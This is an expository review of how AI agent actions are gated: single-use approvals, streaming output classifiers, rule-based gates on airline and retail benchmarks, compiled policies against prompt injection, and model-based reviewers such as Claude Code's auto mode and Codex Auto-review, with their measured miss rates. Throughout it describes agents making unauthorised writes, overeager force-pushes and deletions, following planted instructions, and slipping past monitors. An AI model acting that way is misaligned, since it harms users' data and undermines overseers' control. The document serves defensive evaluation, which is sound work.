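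Asking the agent to be careful achieves less than using a database that rejects the write, because the agent may not check. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tried rewriting users' requests so that the agent would confirm the state immediately before acting. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, combining this method with state monitoring and tool merging reduced the share of runs with such flaws from 12% to 8% on 66 tasks.

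### Binding an approval to one execution

Permission to change a resource may end while the resource itself stays the same. A manager might approve a program's release and then withdraw the approval, but a version check would still pass because the program's version hasn't changed. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 published security flaws, all since fixed, in three agent products. In 12, the approval did not cover the action the product executed, although nothing had changed between approval and execution. In the other five, the approval survived a change that should have ended it, such as a rewritten script.

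The remedy is to treat an approval as a record about one exact action and to check that record when the action takes effect. The following sketch combines the main parts:

```
on approval:
    save {fingerprint of tool, target and all arguments;
          version of the target; expiry time; used = false}

on execution, as one indivisible step:
    refuse unless the call has the same fingerprint
    refuse unless the target is still at that version
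    refuse if the approval is revoked, expired or used
    set used = true
    carry out the call
```

The fingerprint is a short code computed from the content, and in practice it changes whenever the content does. An approval for an email to one address therefore doesn't cover the same email to two addresses. The expiry time limits how old the approver's knowledge can be. Each approval can be used only once because a network reply may get lost after the action has succeeded. An agent that receives no reply may try again, and if the approval were reusable, one approved refund could become two.

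All the facts must also belong to the same approval. Suppose somebody gives approval 3 when a support ticket is at version 7. The ticket moves to version 8, somebody gives approval 4 for the new version, and then revokes it. Approval 3 is still live. A careless gate asks whether any live approval exists (number 3) and whether any approval matches the current version (number 4), and allows the change, though nobody's live approval covers version 8. In symbols, the gate should require

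∃ approval *J* such that, for every condition *s*, *J* satisfies *s*,

and the careless gate requires only that, for every condition *s*, some approval satisfies *s*.

Checking an approval and writing the data in one indivisible step is harder when separate services hold the approvals and the data. Zheng and colleagues tested a design that asked a separate authorisation service and then wrote to the database. It let unsafe writes through in 9.1% of the forced trials, when a revocation arrived between the check and the write. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the approval service issues a short-lived reservation for the exact action, and the data service uses it up as part of the write. If the reservation expires first, a legitimate action fails and the agent has to ask again.

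In tests with the coding agent OpenHands, three models wrote and published bug fixes, and the experimenter revoked permission to publish to production partway through. When the publishing step checked only the state of the resource, the fix still went to production in all 12 cases. When it checked the approval, no fix went to production, and in 11 of the 12 cases the agent published to a staging system instead, which the instructions had named as a permitted alternative. The added checks took less than a millisecond on average in a process of about 50 milliseconds. This protection is guaranteed only if the policy lists every relevant fact and every protected action goes through the checked service.

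The models rarely noticed on their own that they had lost an approval. In another of Santos-Grueiro's experiments, the prompt stated the authorisation rule, but the models received no notice when an approval was lost. All five mostly completed their tasks with unauthorised effects, even when they had a tool that would have revealed the loss.

A more informative refusal can reduce pointless retries. When Zheng and colleagues told small open models only that the version had changed and showed them a possibly outdated copy of the record, the models tried the unsafe action again after 48.2% of blocks. When the models were given the current record and the name of the failed condition, they tried again after 1.6% of blocks. The database would have blocked the retries anyway, but each retry takes time and gives an imperfect gate another chance to let an unsafe action through.

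### Holding or streaming text

A harness can't run a tool call until the call is complete, so holding it for a check adds only the time the check takes. But chat programs usually display answers to people as the model generates them. Suppose a model generates a 600-token answer at 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second. If a gate holds the whole answer, the reader sees nothing for 12 seconds plus the time the check takes. If the gate checks batches of 25 tokens, the first words can appear after little more than half a second.

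Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers take the streaming approach. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples it generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. In the original version, one classifier checked the user's input and another checked the output as it streamed. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design that reviews such safeguards, reports that the classifiers reduced the success rate of 10,000 artificial attacks from 86% to 4.4%. They raised refusals on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimated the added computation from the number of tokens in 1,000 real exchanges, so the figure doesn't measure how long users waited.

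*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, whose classifier reads each batch of output together with the user's input, because a passage that looks harmless alone may be harmful as an answer to a particular question. On its own, this change made the system use about 50% more compute than the previous one. The researchers then added a first classifier that needs less compute, checks everything, and passes about 10% of traffic to the second. Many false alarms from the first classifier are acceptable because they lead to a second check, not a refusal. Together with other optimisations, this cut compute use by a factor of 5.4.

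A further saving came from a linear probe, a small calculation on numbers that the main model has already produced while generating the text. The probe gives each token a score *z*, and in training the researchers averaged the scores over the last *M* tokens:

*z̄*(*t*) = [*z*(*t*) + *z*(*t* − 1) + … + *z*(*t* − *M* + 1)] / *M*

Averaging makes a single odd token less likely to get a harmless answer flagged. The final system screens everything with a probe, then uses a probe combined with a separate classifier for the second check. It uses a fortieth of the compute of the version with one large classifier. As a rough check, 23.7% × 1.5 ÷ 40 is about 0.9%, close to the overhead of roughly 1% that *Exstill* reports for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

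The new system flagged 50 of every 100,000 exchanges in production traffic, while its predecessor produced 380 extra refusals per 100,000. Cunningham and colleagues measured the new system's rate by running it in log-only mode, which they call shadow deployment. Some of the flagged exchanges may have been real attacks, so the rate of wrong flags could be lower than 50 per 100,000.

A streaming check is a gate only if the program holds each batch until the classifier approves it. Otherwise the classifier can only cut short an answer that the user has already begun to read. *Exstill* notes that OpenAI sometimes runs its own safety classifier alongside the model to save time.

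Even a strict batch-by-batch gate can't retract text it has already released, and some text becomes harmful only when later text completes it. Factual errors can get through in a similar way. The chatbot's statement that Jake Moffatt could apply within 90 days was enough to mislead him, so a check that needed the rest of the answer to spot the mistake would have come too late. A company that lets a chatbot state refund terms may therefore do better to check the whole answer before showing any of it, despite the delay. For the unattended agent whose final line signals to a scheduler that the daily digest is ready, the delay causes almost no problem because nobody is watching the words appear.

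## Gates built from fixed rules

The simplest gate is an ordinary function. It takes the name of the tool, the arguments of the call and the current state of the system, and returns one of two verdicts:

g(tool, arguments, state) → {allow, reject}

A gate built from fixed rules is a function that calls no model and changes nothing. It is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same verdict. A programmer can test it like any other code, and it runs in microseconds. Somebody has to state the rule exactly, though, which is difficult because company policies are usually written for people to interpret.

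### A rule for cancelling a booking

τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for testing agents, comes with a written policy for an airline. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, reproduce its rules on cancellation. The agent may not cancel a trip once the passenger has flown any part of it. Otherwise it may cancel if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, if the airline cancelled the flight, if the ticket is business class, or if the customer has insurance that covers their reason for cancelling. As a gate, this might look as follows:

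```
cancellation_gate(tool, args, state):
    if tool is not "cancel_reservation":            return ALLOW
    booking = state.reservations[args.reservation_id]
    if any flight in booking has been flown:
        return REJECT, "part of the trip has been flown"
    if state.now - booking.created <= 24 hours:     return ALLOW
    if booking.cancelled_by_airline:                return ALLOW
    if booking.cabin is "business":                 return ALLOW
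    if booking.insured and args.reason in COVERED:  return ALLOW
    return REJECT, "no ground for cancellation applies"
```

Suppose a customer booked an uninsured economy ticket 30 hours ago but tells the agent they booked it this morning. The agent may accept this claim and propose the cancellation. Because the gate reads the booking time from the database and never reads the conversation, it finds no grounds for cancelling and rejects the call.

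The insurance condition is weaker. The database records whether the customer has insurance, but the agent has only the customer's word for why they are cancelling. The gate can check that the stated reason is on the list of covered ones, but not that it is true. Even the check against the list is easy to leave out. Yu and colleagues' hand-written rules passed a cancellation for a reason that the insurance didn't cover, and a language model flagged it when asked to review some of the calls that had passed.

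### Tools that carry out forbidden calls

A gate like this is useful only if the tool would otherwise carry out the forbidden cancellation. The cancellation tool in the airline part of τ²-bench would, because it checks only that the reservation exists before cancelling it. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) calls such tools policy-permissive. The policy exists only as text in the model's instructions, and the tool runs any well-formed call.

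A forbidden call therefore produces no error. The agent may report that it has finished, and the transcript looks normal, but the database is wrong. When Reddy and colleagues ran the 50 airline tasks with gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, 78% of the failures were silent in this way. An operator can't rerun the failed tasks, because nothing shows which ones failed.

They wrote four gates. One checks whether a booking is eligible for cancellation, much as in the code above. Another rejects changes to the number of passengers, which the policy forbids. A third checks changes to baggage against the customer's allowance, and the last rejects a write to any record that the agent hasn't read in that session. The gates run in order until one rejects the call, and a gate fails open if its own code crashes.

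With five trials of each task, the gates raised the share of successful trials from 29.6% to 42.0%, a gain of 12.4 points with a 95% confidence interval of 4.0 to 21.2. The researchers then ran 15 more trials of each task with new seeds, the numbers that set the random choices in a run. The gates raised success from 30.8% to 43.1%, almost the same gain. The agent also became more consistent, succeeding in all five trials on 26% of tasks with the gates, compared with 8% without them.

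The improvement appeared mainly on the 26 tasks where the gates rejected something, as we would expect if the gates caused it. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The same gates raised success from 61.2% to 71.6% with gpt-5.2, a much stronger model. This result is less certain because the researchers did not replicate it and the confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. The stronger model still proposed forbidden writes, and the gates rejected at least one call in 43 of 250 trials. Newer models may break the policy less often, which would leave fewer calls for the gates to reject.

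The advantage of reading the database is especially clear in one task, where the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. Across several models and settings, agents with the gates handled this task correctly in all 16 trials, while no ungated configuration did so more than once in 16.

### How often each rule was right

The overall gain conceals large differences between the rules. Reddy and colleagues compared each blocked call with the benchmark's reference solution. They counted a block as right if the solution also avoided that write and as wrong if the solution included it. The share of right blocks is the gate's precision. They audited the four gates and a fifth candidate, a rule about basic economy tickets that they left out of the final set:

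| Rule | Precision | Right blocks | Change in success when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 100% | 161 of 161 | −2 |
| Passenger count | 100% | 9 of 9 | +4 |
| Basic economy | 83% | 15 of 18 | +6 |
| Read before writing | 78% | 70 of 90 | +3 |
| Baggage allowance | 5% | 2 of 42 | +3 |

Together, the five rules were right in 257 of 320 blocks, or 80%. That figure makes the gate look fairly good, but the baggage rule was wrong 40 times out of 42. The baggage and cancellation rules are equally deterministic, which means only that a faulty rule makes the same mistake every time.

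Precision differs from both of the error rates defined earlier. The cancellation rule's 161 right blocks don't include the forbidden cancellations it let through, so its false-negative rate could still be high. The audit is also somewhat generous, because it would count a block as right if the agent proposed a write that the policy allows but the reference solution doesn't need.

The researchers conclude that the cancellation rule accounts for almost all of the 12-point gain. This has some support, since it was the only rule whose removal lowered success. But removing it from the set of five lowered success by only 2 points, which seems too little for a rule responsible for most of the gain. Differences of a few points may well be noise in an experiment of this size. The audit supports fixing or dropping the baggage rule much more clearly than it supports a ranking of the others.

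An audit like this also has to be repeated whenever the model or the policy changes. With gpt-5.2, results worsened on three tasks where the gates rejected calls, although gains elsewhere outweighed these losses.

### Where the gates did not help

In τ²-bench's retail tasks, the tools enforce much of the policy. A call to cancel an order that has already shipped returns an error and changes nothing, so the agent can try something else. A gate that repeats the tool's check can therefore only add mistakes. On eight of these tasks, the agent succeeded in 40 of 64 trials without a set of retail gates and 37 of 64 with them. The difference could be chance, though Reddy and colleagues attribute most of it to a bug that made a gate block corrected retries.

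They also tried a gate on 200 entries from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool use. The gate rejected nothing, and the success rate was 51.0% with it and 52.5% without it. Most bad calls in this benchmark return errors too. This suggests that whoever controls a tool should put the rule inside it, as Railway did with its delay on deletions. A separate gate is useful when the people running the gate can't change the tool.

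Blocking a wrong action also doesn't supply the right one. On one airline task, the gate repeatedly rejected the agent's call, and the agent never found a plan that the policy allowed. The agent failed all five trials, although the gate did prevent the forbidden write to the database.

The paper's list of limitations is long, and four items affect how far the result can be trusted:

- The researchers wrote the gates and tested them on the same 50 tasks. New seeds show that the gain is stable on those tasks, but not that it would carry over to others.
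- Each rejection includes a reason. Some of the gain may come from that hint and not from the block. The earlier finding that models retry far less when told which condition failed makes this plausible.
- Nobody tested whether a more forceful prompt, or asking the model to review its own plan, would have done as well. A prompt could not help where the customer lies about the facts, but many failures involve no lie.
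- All the positive results come from one domain. The researchers looked for a second benchmark with permissive tools, checkable rules and tasks that tempt agents to break them, and found none.

*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) reports a less favourable result for a different set of code guards on the airline tasks. The guards came from ToolGuard, which uses a language model to write guard code for each tool from the policy. With GPT 5.4 as the agent, average success fell from 64.0% to 57.5%, while the share of tasks on which all four runs succeeded rose from 46.0% to 52.0%.

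Both could happen because the guards affected two kinds of task differently. On tasks where the agent had to withhold a forbidden change, average success rose from 86.5% to 96.9%. On tasks that required a permitted change, it fell from 43.3% to 21.2%. The guards apparently blocked legitimate work too, but mostly on tasks the agent completed only some of the time, since the share of permitted changes that succeeded in all four runs stayed at 19.2%. Whether rules improve an agent's overall success thus depends on how many legitimate calls they block.

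### Producing rules without writing them by hand

Four rules are easy to write by hand, but a company with hundreds of tools and a long policy document would need many more. Several research groups now use language models to write the rules, and their methods differ mainly in when the model writes them.

Yu and colleagues compile a written policy into rules once, before the agent starts. A model reads each clause five times and proposes rules, choosing conditions from a fixed list that programmers have already coded. An ordinary program then checks the proposals, many of which cannot work. For example, the model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated. The rule also blocked the two tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could have proceeded until the program exempted them. The program repaired or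 rejected 37% of the proposals for the airline and 13% for the retailer because of such structural faults. In a test with all the checks switched off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function.

A rule can also run without errors but misstate the policy it was compiled from. Under a telephone company's policy, agents had to check that a bill was overdue before asking for payment. The compiled rule forbade asking for payment while a bill was overdue, which is nearly the opposite. The researchers caught the mistake by replaying recorded conversations. In runs that had succeeded, the rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests.

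The researchers did not catch a subtler error in time. The airline's policy forbids modifying basic economy flights but lets those passengers upgrade their cabin. The same tool does both, so the compiled rule blocked upgrades too. The researchers' hand-written rules for measuring violations contained the same mistake, so the error could not show up in the measurements, but a language model found it during a review.

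The share of the agent's airline writes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% with the ten compiled rules in place. For the retailer, it fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The 66.3% assumes that every write needs its own confirmation from the customer. If one "yes" may cover several announced changes, the airline baseline is 36.8%. The gated agent also made a third as many airline writes, because the gate refused 226 attempts. Average task success for the airline still rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, though this difference could be due to chance. Task success for the retailer barely changed.

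Just over half of the remaining retail violations involved two clauses that the compiler never turned into rules. A missing rule is hard to notice because it raises no error and blocks nothing. The company behind the system has not released its code, so outsiders can inspect the printed rules but can't reproduce the compilation.

A fixed policy suits an agent with one job, but a personal assistant may need to send money in one task and have no reason to do so in the next. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore has a model write a new policy for each request. The model is given only the request and the tools' documentation, so an email with planted instructions can't influence the initial policy. For "Pay my Acme invoice", the policy requires the agent to read the list of invoices first, and then permits a payment only to Acme and only for an amount on that list. The gate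 must therefore keep a record of earlier calls and their results, like the mechanism that blocks sending after a file has been read. If the request is to carry out a to-do list, the model leaves part of the policy blank and fills it in once the agent has fetched the list.

The researchers tested these policies by supposing that an attacker controlled the agent completely and checking whether the policy allowed any series of calls that reached the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of short office, travel and banking tasks with planted instructions, the policies ruled out 93% to 95% of 949 attacks. A plain list of permitted tools for each task ruled out 83% to 87%. On Toolathlon, which has longer tasks, the researchers chose attacks that misuse the same tools the task needs. The policies ruled out 65% of these 212 attacks, and the lists ruled out 32%.

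The agents completed almost as many tasks with a policy as without one, at most five fewer of AgentDojo's 97. The main drawback is time, since writing the policy took 43 to 100 seconds per AgentDojo task, around two-thirds of the total time. The model must also predict what the data will look like. In one case a policy required "London Luxury Hotel", as in the user's request, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". After a denial on AgentDojo, the agent went on to make a permitted call in only 17 of 54 cases. When it didn't, this was often because the blocked action was the purpose of the task.

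*ActGov*, the system from Zhang and colleagues that checks each call against formally verified rules, does use a model while the agent works, but only to answer fixed questions. For example, the model classifies whether an argument came from the user or from an untrusted source, and the rules turn its answers into a verdict. Before deployment, another model proposes the rules, and a solver searches for any combination of answers that the rules would allow although a stated safety requirement forbids it. If the solver finds one, the rules go back for revision. In symbols, it looks for a record *r* and a verdict *v* such that

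policy(*r*, *v*) ∧ ¬requirement(*r*, *v*).

If no such pair exists, the rules satisfy the requirement for every possible record. The proof doesn't cover whether the model's answers are correct. If the model classifies an attacker's account number as the user's own, the rules may allow the payment even when they are applied correctly. By the definition at the start of this section, only the final step of this gate is deterministic.

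In tests with four agent models, no attacks succeeded on AgentDojo and at most 0.7% succeeded on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks. Without a defence, 3.1% to 11.1% succeeded, so these attacks were fairly weak to begin with. The rules usually reduced success on legitimate tasks. With DeepSeek-v4-pro, task success on AgentDyn without attacks fell from 76.7% to 60.0%. People reviewed the rules in the main experiment, and rules produced without review did worse, with task success of 53.3% at best.

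The rules did not transfer well either. When Zhang and colleagues applied rules developed on AgentDojo to AgentDyn, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 10% of its tasks. They describe this as safe behaviour in unfamiliar conditions, but a gate that rejected every action would also prevent every attack. A company that adds new tools to its agent would probably have to develop the rules again.

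### What a rule can decide

All these gates need rules that a program can decide from the arguments and the state. If the right verdict depends on anything else, no rule can always be right. Tiffany and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to "reply to Bob" when the inbox contains emails from two different Bobs. If the agent proposes to answer the first Bob, the call is correct only if the user meant him, but the tool, the arguments and the inbox are the same either way. A rule returns the same verdict for the same inputs, so it must be wrong in one of the two cases. Giving it the user's request as well wouldn't help, because the words are also the same, so somebody has to ask the user which Bob they meant.

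More often the information exists, but only in a form that a fixed rule can't interpret. In one of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the user asks the agent to pay the bill in the file `bill-december-2023.txt`. The account number appears only in that file. In the attacked version, the file instead contains instructions to send money to an attacker's account. Yu and colleagues use a rule that permits payments only to recipients whom the user has named or paid before. It blocks both the attacker's account and the genuine one, because the user has named neither. A looser rule that accepted any account number in a file the user mentioned would allow both payments. A person who read the file would probably notice the difference at once, but the only difference either rule can detect is in the digits of the account number.

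How much fixed rules lower success depends on the task. The rule about recipients lowered success on banking tasks without attacks only from 79.2% to 70.8%, because people mostly pay accounts they name or have used before. Similar rules for Slack lowered it from 90.5% to 14.3%. On Slack, an assistant that summarises an article a colleague posted and sends the summary to the team has to act on links and names it finds by reading, as a hijacked assistant would.

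An action can also satisfy a rule without being what the user wanted. In 8 of 288 attacked banking runs, the planted instructions asked for a transfer that mentioned the account number of someone the user had recently had dinner with, and the agent sent the money to that person. The rule allowed the transfer because the user had paid them before. On both of their benchmarks, Tiffany and colleagues found that more than 80% of the attacks their policies failed to rule out likewise depended on meaning, for instance through the wording of a message or the contents of a file that the agent was allowed to write.

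Some judgements can be turned into facts that a rule can check. A program can't tell whether a customer wants a change, but it can require the agent to describe the change and then check that the customer answered "yes". In Yu and colleagues' airline tests, this requirement accounted for 61% of the blocks. Each "yes" covers one attempt, like the single-use approvals described earlier. In one conversation, the customer confirmed a booking, but it failed because of a formatting error. The agent retried without asking again, and the gate blocked it. The agent could then have asked for another "yes", but it told the customer that it couldn't complete the booking and transferred them to a person.

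Rules attached to write operations also miss procedural mistakes that involve no write. Kang and colleagues found that 54% of the requirements in τ²-bench's telephone-support policy concern the order of steps. An agent may have to diagnose a fault, tell the customer which setting to change on their phone and then verify the result. If it skips the diagnosis, the customer may change the wrong setting, and the gate has no write to reject. A rule could check the order if the program recorded each step as a fact, but most of these steps are sentences in a conversation. A person or a second model has to judge whether a sentence amounts to a diagnosis.

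## Gates built from a second model

Fixed rules cannot settle whether "clean up old branches" covers branches on a remote server. A language model can read the request alongside the proposed command and judge whether the request authorises the command, even if nobody anticipated that kind of request. It can also make unexpected mistakes, so its builders have to estimate its error rates by experiment.

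Anthropic has published the most detail about such a gate. Claude Code's auto mode replaces most requests for the user's approval with a classifier, a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked. In current versions, interactive terminal sessions start in auto mode unless the user or their company chooses otherwise.

### Auto mode step by step

Most tool calls never reach the classifier. In simplified form, the gate works like this:

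```
auto_mode(call, transcript):
    if a user rule forbids the call:                          return DENY
    if the tool only reads, or a narrow user rule allows it:  return ALLOW
    if the call edits a file inside the project:              return ALLOW
    if fast_filter(call, transcript) is "allow":              return ALLOW
    return reasoned_review(call, transcript)                  # ALLOW or DENY
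```

The read-only tools come from a fixed list and include file search and code navigation. Users can add their own rules, such as always allowing a code formatter to run. Auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one that allows every Python command, because it would let the most dangerous calls bypass the classifier. Narrow rules stay in force, though Anthropic warns that they can still let a destructive argument through unchecked. A setting suspends these rules too, but it adds a delay to every shell command.

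Edits inside the project skip the classifier because checking each one would slow ordinary programming, and because a programmer can review and reverse them through version control. That reasoning applies better to source code than to files that control something outside the project.

Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, new sub-agents and edits elsewhere on the machine. The fast filter is instructed to err towards blocking and generates a single token, yes or no. If it flags the call, the second stage gets the same prompt, except that the final instruction is to reason carefully before giving a verdict. Because the rest of the prompt is identical, the second stage can reuse most of the computation from the first. Both stages originally ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the default is now Sonnet 5.

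The prompt contains rules in ordinary prose. It tells the classifier to judge an action by what it would do, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier must consider the script's contents. More than twenty default rules forbid actions such as deleting cloud storage in bulk, disabling logs or running production deployments. Some are hard denials, which apply whatever the user has asked for. Others don't apply if the user described the exact action. Under Anthropic's current rules, "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites the history on the server, while "force-push this branch" does. If the server returns no verdict on an action, Claude Code denies it.

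### What the classifier reads

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's own prose and the results of the calls.

The agent's prose could mislead a classifier that read it, for example by claiming that an action is safe because the user approved it earlier. Tool results are also a risk because they can contain planted instructions. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to an outside address, and the agent tries to follow it. The classifier never receives the file, so the planted text can't influence the verdict. The classifier can still block the call because the user never asked for passwords to be sent anywhere.

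Anthropic's engineers also tried adding the agent's prose and the tool results to the classifier's input. This made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, perhaps because a longer transcript is harder to read and gives the agent's framing more chance to influence the decision. The classifier missed the fewest overeager actions when it was given only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

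Removing tool results prevents the classifier from determining where a value came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the agent may have found the ID in a list of the user's jobs or invented it. The classifier receives the same text in both cases. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a partial remedy, in which the harness supplies selected facts. For instance, the classifier now receives the repository's current status before a command that could discard uncommitted work. This seems better than restoring all the tool results, since it adds the relevant fact without everything else the agent has read.

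The agent still reads tool results, so a separate probe scans them for planted instructions. If the probe finds any, it adds a warning and passes the result on to the agent, so it does not act as a gate.

Sub-agents need extra checks because their instructions come from the main agent. In a sub-agent's transcript, those instructions appear where the user's messages would normally be, so a task the user never wanted looks authorised. The classifier therefore checks each task when the main agent delegates it, while the user's real messages are still available, and can refuse it. It runs again when the sub-agent finishes, in case something the sub-agent read has hijacked it. This second check covers all the sub-agent's actions but only attaches a warning to the results. It is a monitor for those actions, which have already happened, though the warning may stop the main agent from relying on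 the results.

### Error rates of the two stages

In March 2026 Anthropic reported how the fast filter performed alone and how the whole classifier performed:

| Test set | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees | Harmless call blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Harmful action missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Harmful action missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

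The second stage reviews only what the filter has flagged, so it can turn a block into permission but never the reverse. False positives can only fall, and misses can only rise. If the filter misses a share *m*₁ of harmful actions and the second stage releases a share *m*₂ of those the filter caught, the overall miss rate is

*m* = *m*₁ + (1 − *m*₁)*m*₂.

Substituting 6.6% and 17% gives an *m*₂ of about 11%, so the second stage released about one in nine of the overeager actions that the filter had caught, along with 95% of the false alarms. An agent making 300 harmless calls would be wrongly blocked about 25 times with the filter alone and about once with both stages, which makes Anthropic's decision to accept more missed overeager actions understandable.

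The 17% is imprecise because it comes from only 52 actions. If nine got through, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. The actions also came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so the set leaves out any harm that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses the engineers examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had approved it. For example, a user might write "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change awaiting review), and the agent might then propose a force-push. The classifier recognises that a force-push is destructive, finds a message that looks like approval, and allows the call without establishing that the message covers overwriting history. It can also treat approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. The engineers tried to correct this by rewording the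 prompt, but every fix they found had drawbacks that outweighed its benefits. Binding each approval to one exact action, as in the fingerprint design described earlier, prevents this mistake but requires the user to approve each action separately.

### The tests of August 2026

When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August, it published two outside tests and an experiment that compared the classifier with 1,053 paid human testers.

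Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, worked with Anthropic for two weeks. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared a set of those that succeeded. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment. Apollo tested the new version on further attacks that Anthropic had no access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

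That combined figure overstates the improvement because it includes the attacks that guided the changes. If the withheld set also started at a 12% miss rate, its new rate would be 12% × 0.5 + 88% × 0.02, or about 7.8%. So most of the improvement seems to carry over to unfamiliar attacks.

Anthropic commissioned the second test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios with planted instructions ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the gate works, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without it. If three models faced 720 attempts each, that is about two successes in 2,160, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop. Trajectory Labs had also tuned the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

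The same test is more informative about OpenAI's gate, an automatic reviewer. With GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03% of attacks succeeded when the agent had full access and 5.83% when the reviewer was on. The reviewer may not account for the whole drop, since that mode also confines the agent to a restricted environment. OpenAI released a new version soon after the test. Willison (2026), a programmer who had predicted a disaster from attacks of this kind, asked for more independent confirmation of the Claude result. Later reports describe successful attacks.

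### A stress test on ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) evaluated auto mode independently and found a much less favourable result, with the gate missing 81% of unauthorised actions. The researchers wrote 128 requests for four routine DevOps jobs: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs on a cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. The requests varied in how explicit they were, how many targets they could match and how risky the environment was.

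For each request, a fixed list stated which targets the agent could touch. If the user asked it to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", it could cancel `job-dev-4812-a` but had to leave `job-dev-4812-s` alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked through the requests in isolated containers with simulated commands, and made 253 attempts to change something:

| Actions | Unauthorised actions allowed | Authorised actions blocked |
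|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| 93 file edits, which skip the classifier | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |
| 160 actions that the classifier checked | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |

Part of the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17% arises because auto mode allows edits to files inside the project without checking them. The simulation kept its records of jobs and stored files in ordinary project files, and when the agent couldn't find the expected command, it edited those records directly. With a real storage service, editing a local file would usually delete nothing. But some teams keep project files that control live systems, and for them the missing coverage matters.

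Coverage does not explain the 70.3%. Anthropic's 52 actions had each seemed wrong to someone, whereas Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets next to each other. The classifier would need the list of jobs and their owners to tell `4812-a` from `4812-s`, but that list is a tool result, which the harness removes. The two tests also define harm differently. Ji and colleagues count any change to a target outside the fixed list, whether or not a person would have objected at the time.

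Ji and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the two figures, and they are right that 81% does not estimate how often auto mode fails in ordinary work. The 70.3% is still serious. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, had cautioned that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous, and ambiguous requests are the main reason to use a model instead of a rule. Of the actions it checked, the classifier blocked 29.7% of the unauthorised ones and 31.9% of the authorised ones, so a block was almost no evidence of whether an action was authorised. The 31.9% is somewhat inflated because the agent retried some blocked commands one by one and each retry counted. Even so, making the classifier stricter would not help much if it can't tell the two groups apart.

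The gate also made little difference to the outcome of whole tasks. The agent completed 32.8% of them safely with auto mode and 29.7% without any permission checks, a difference of four tasks in 128.

The study has some weaknesses. Claude Opus labelled the actions, although a person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 44. The agent attempted each request only once. Deleting stored files accounted for 78 of the 115 misses; without those tasks, the overall miss rate would be 64%. The test dates from April, before Anthropic strengthened the classifier, so the current version may do better.

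### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files and edit within chosen folders but has no network access. Actions the sandbox permits run without review. For any other action, the agent must request approval. In Auto-review mode, a second Codex agent reviews the request instead of a person.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the division of work with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. The OpenAI team's reason for separating the roles is that training pushes the main agent to complete the task, so it may treat an approval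 boundary as another obstacle.

The reviewer reads more than auto mode's classifier does. According to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, it typically receives the user's messages, the agent's visible messages and the relevant tool results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does. Such a reviewer could find out who owns a job before allowing the agent to cancel it. However, it is also exposed to the agent's account of events and to any text a stranger has planted. The Trajectory Labs figures don't show which design is better, because the two gates were checking the actions of different models.

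In OpenAI's own tests, the reviewer denied 90.3% of artificial overeager actions. It denied 99.3% of prompt-injection cases in three categories of attack, but 90.2% when the test included all categories, including destructive deletions. Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional actions it missed too minor to block.

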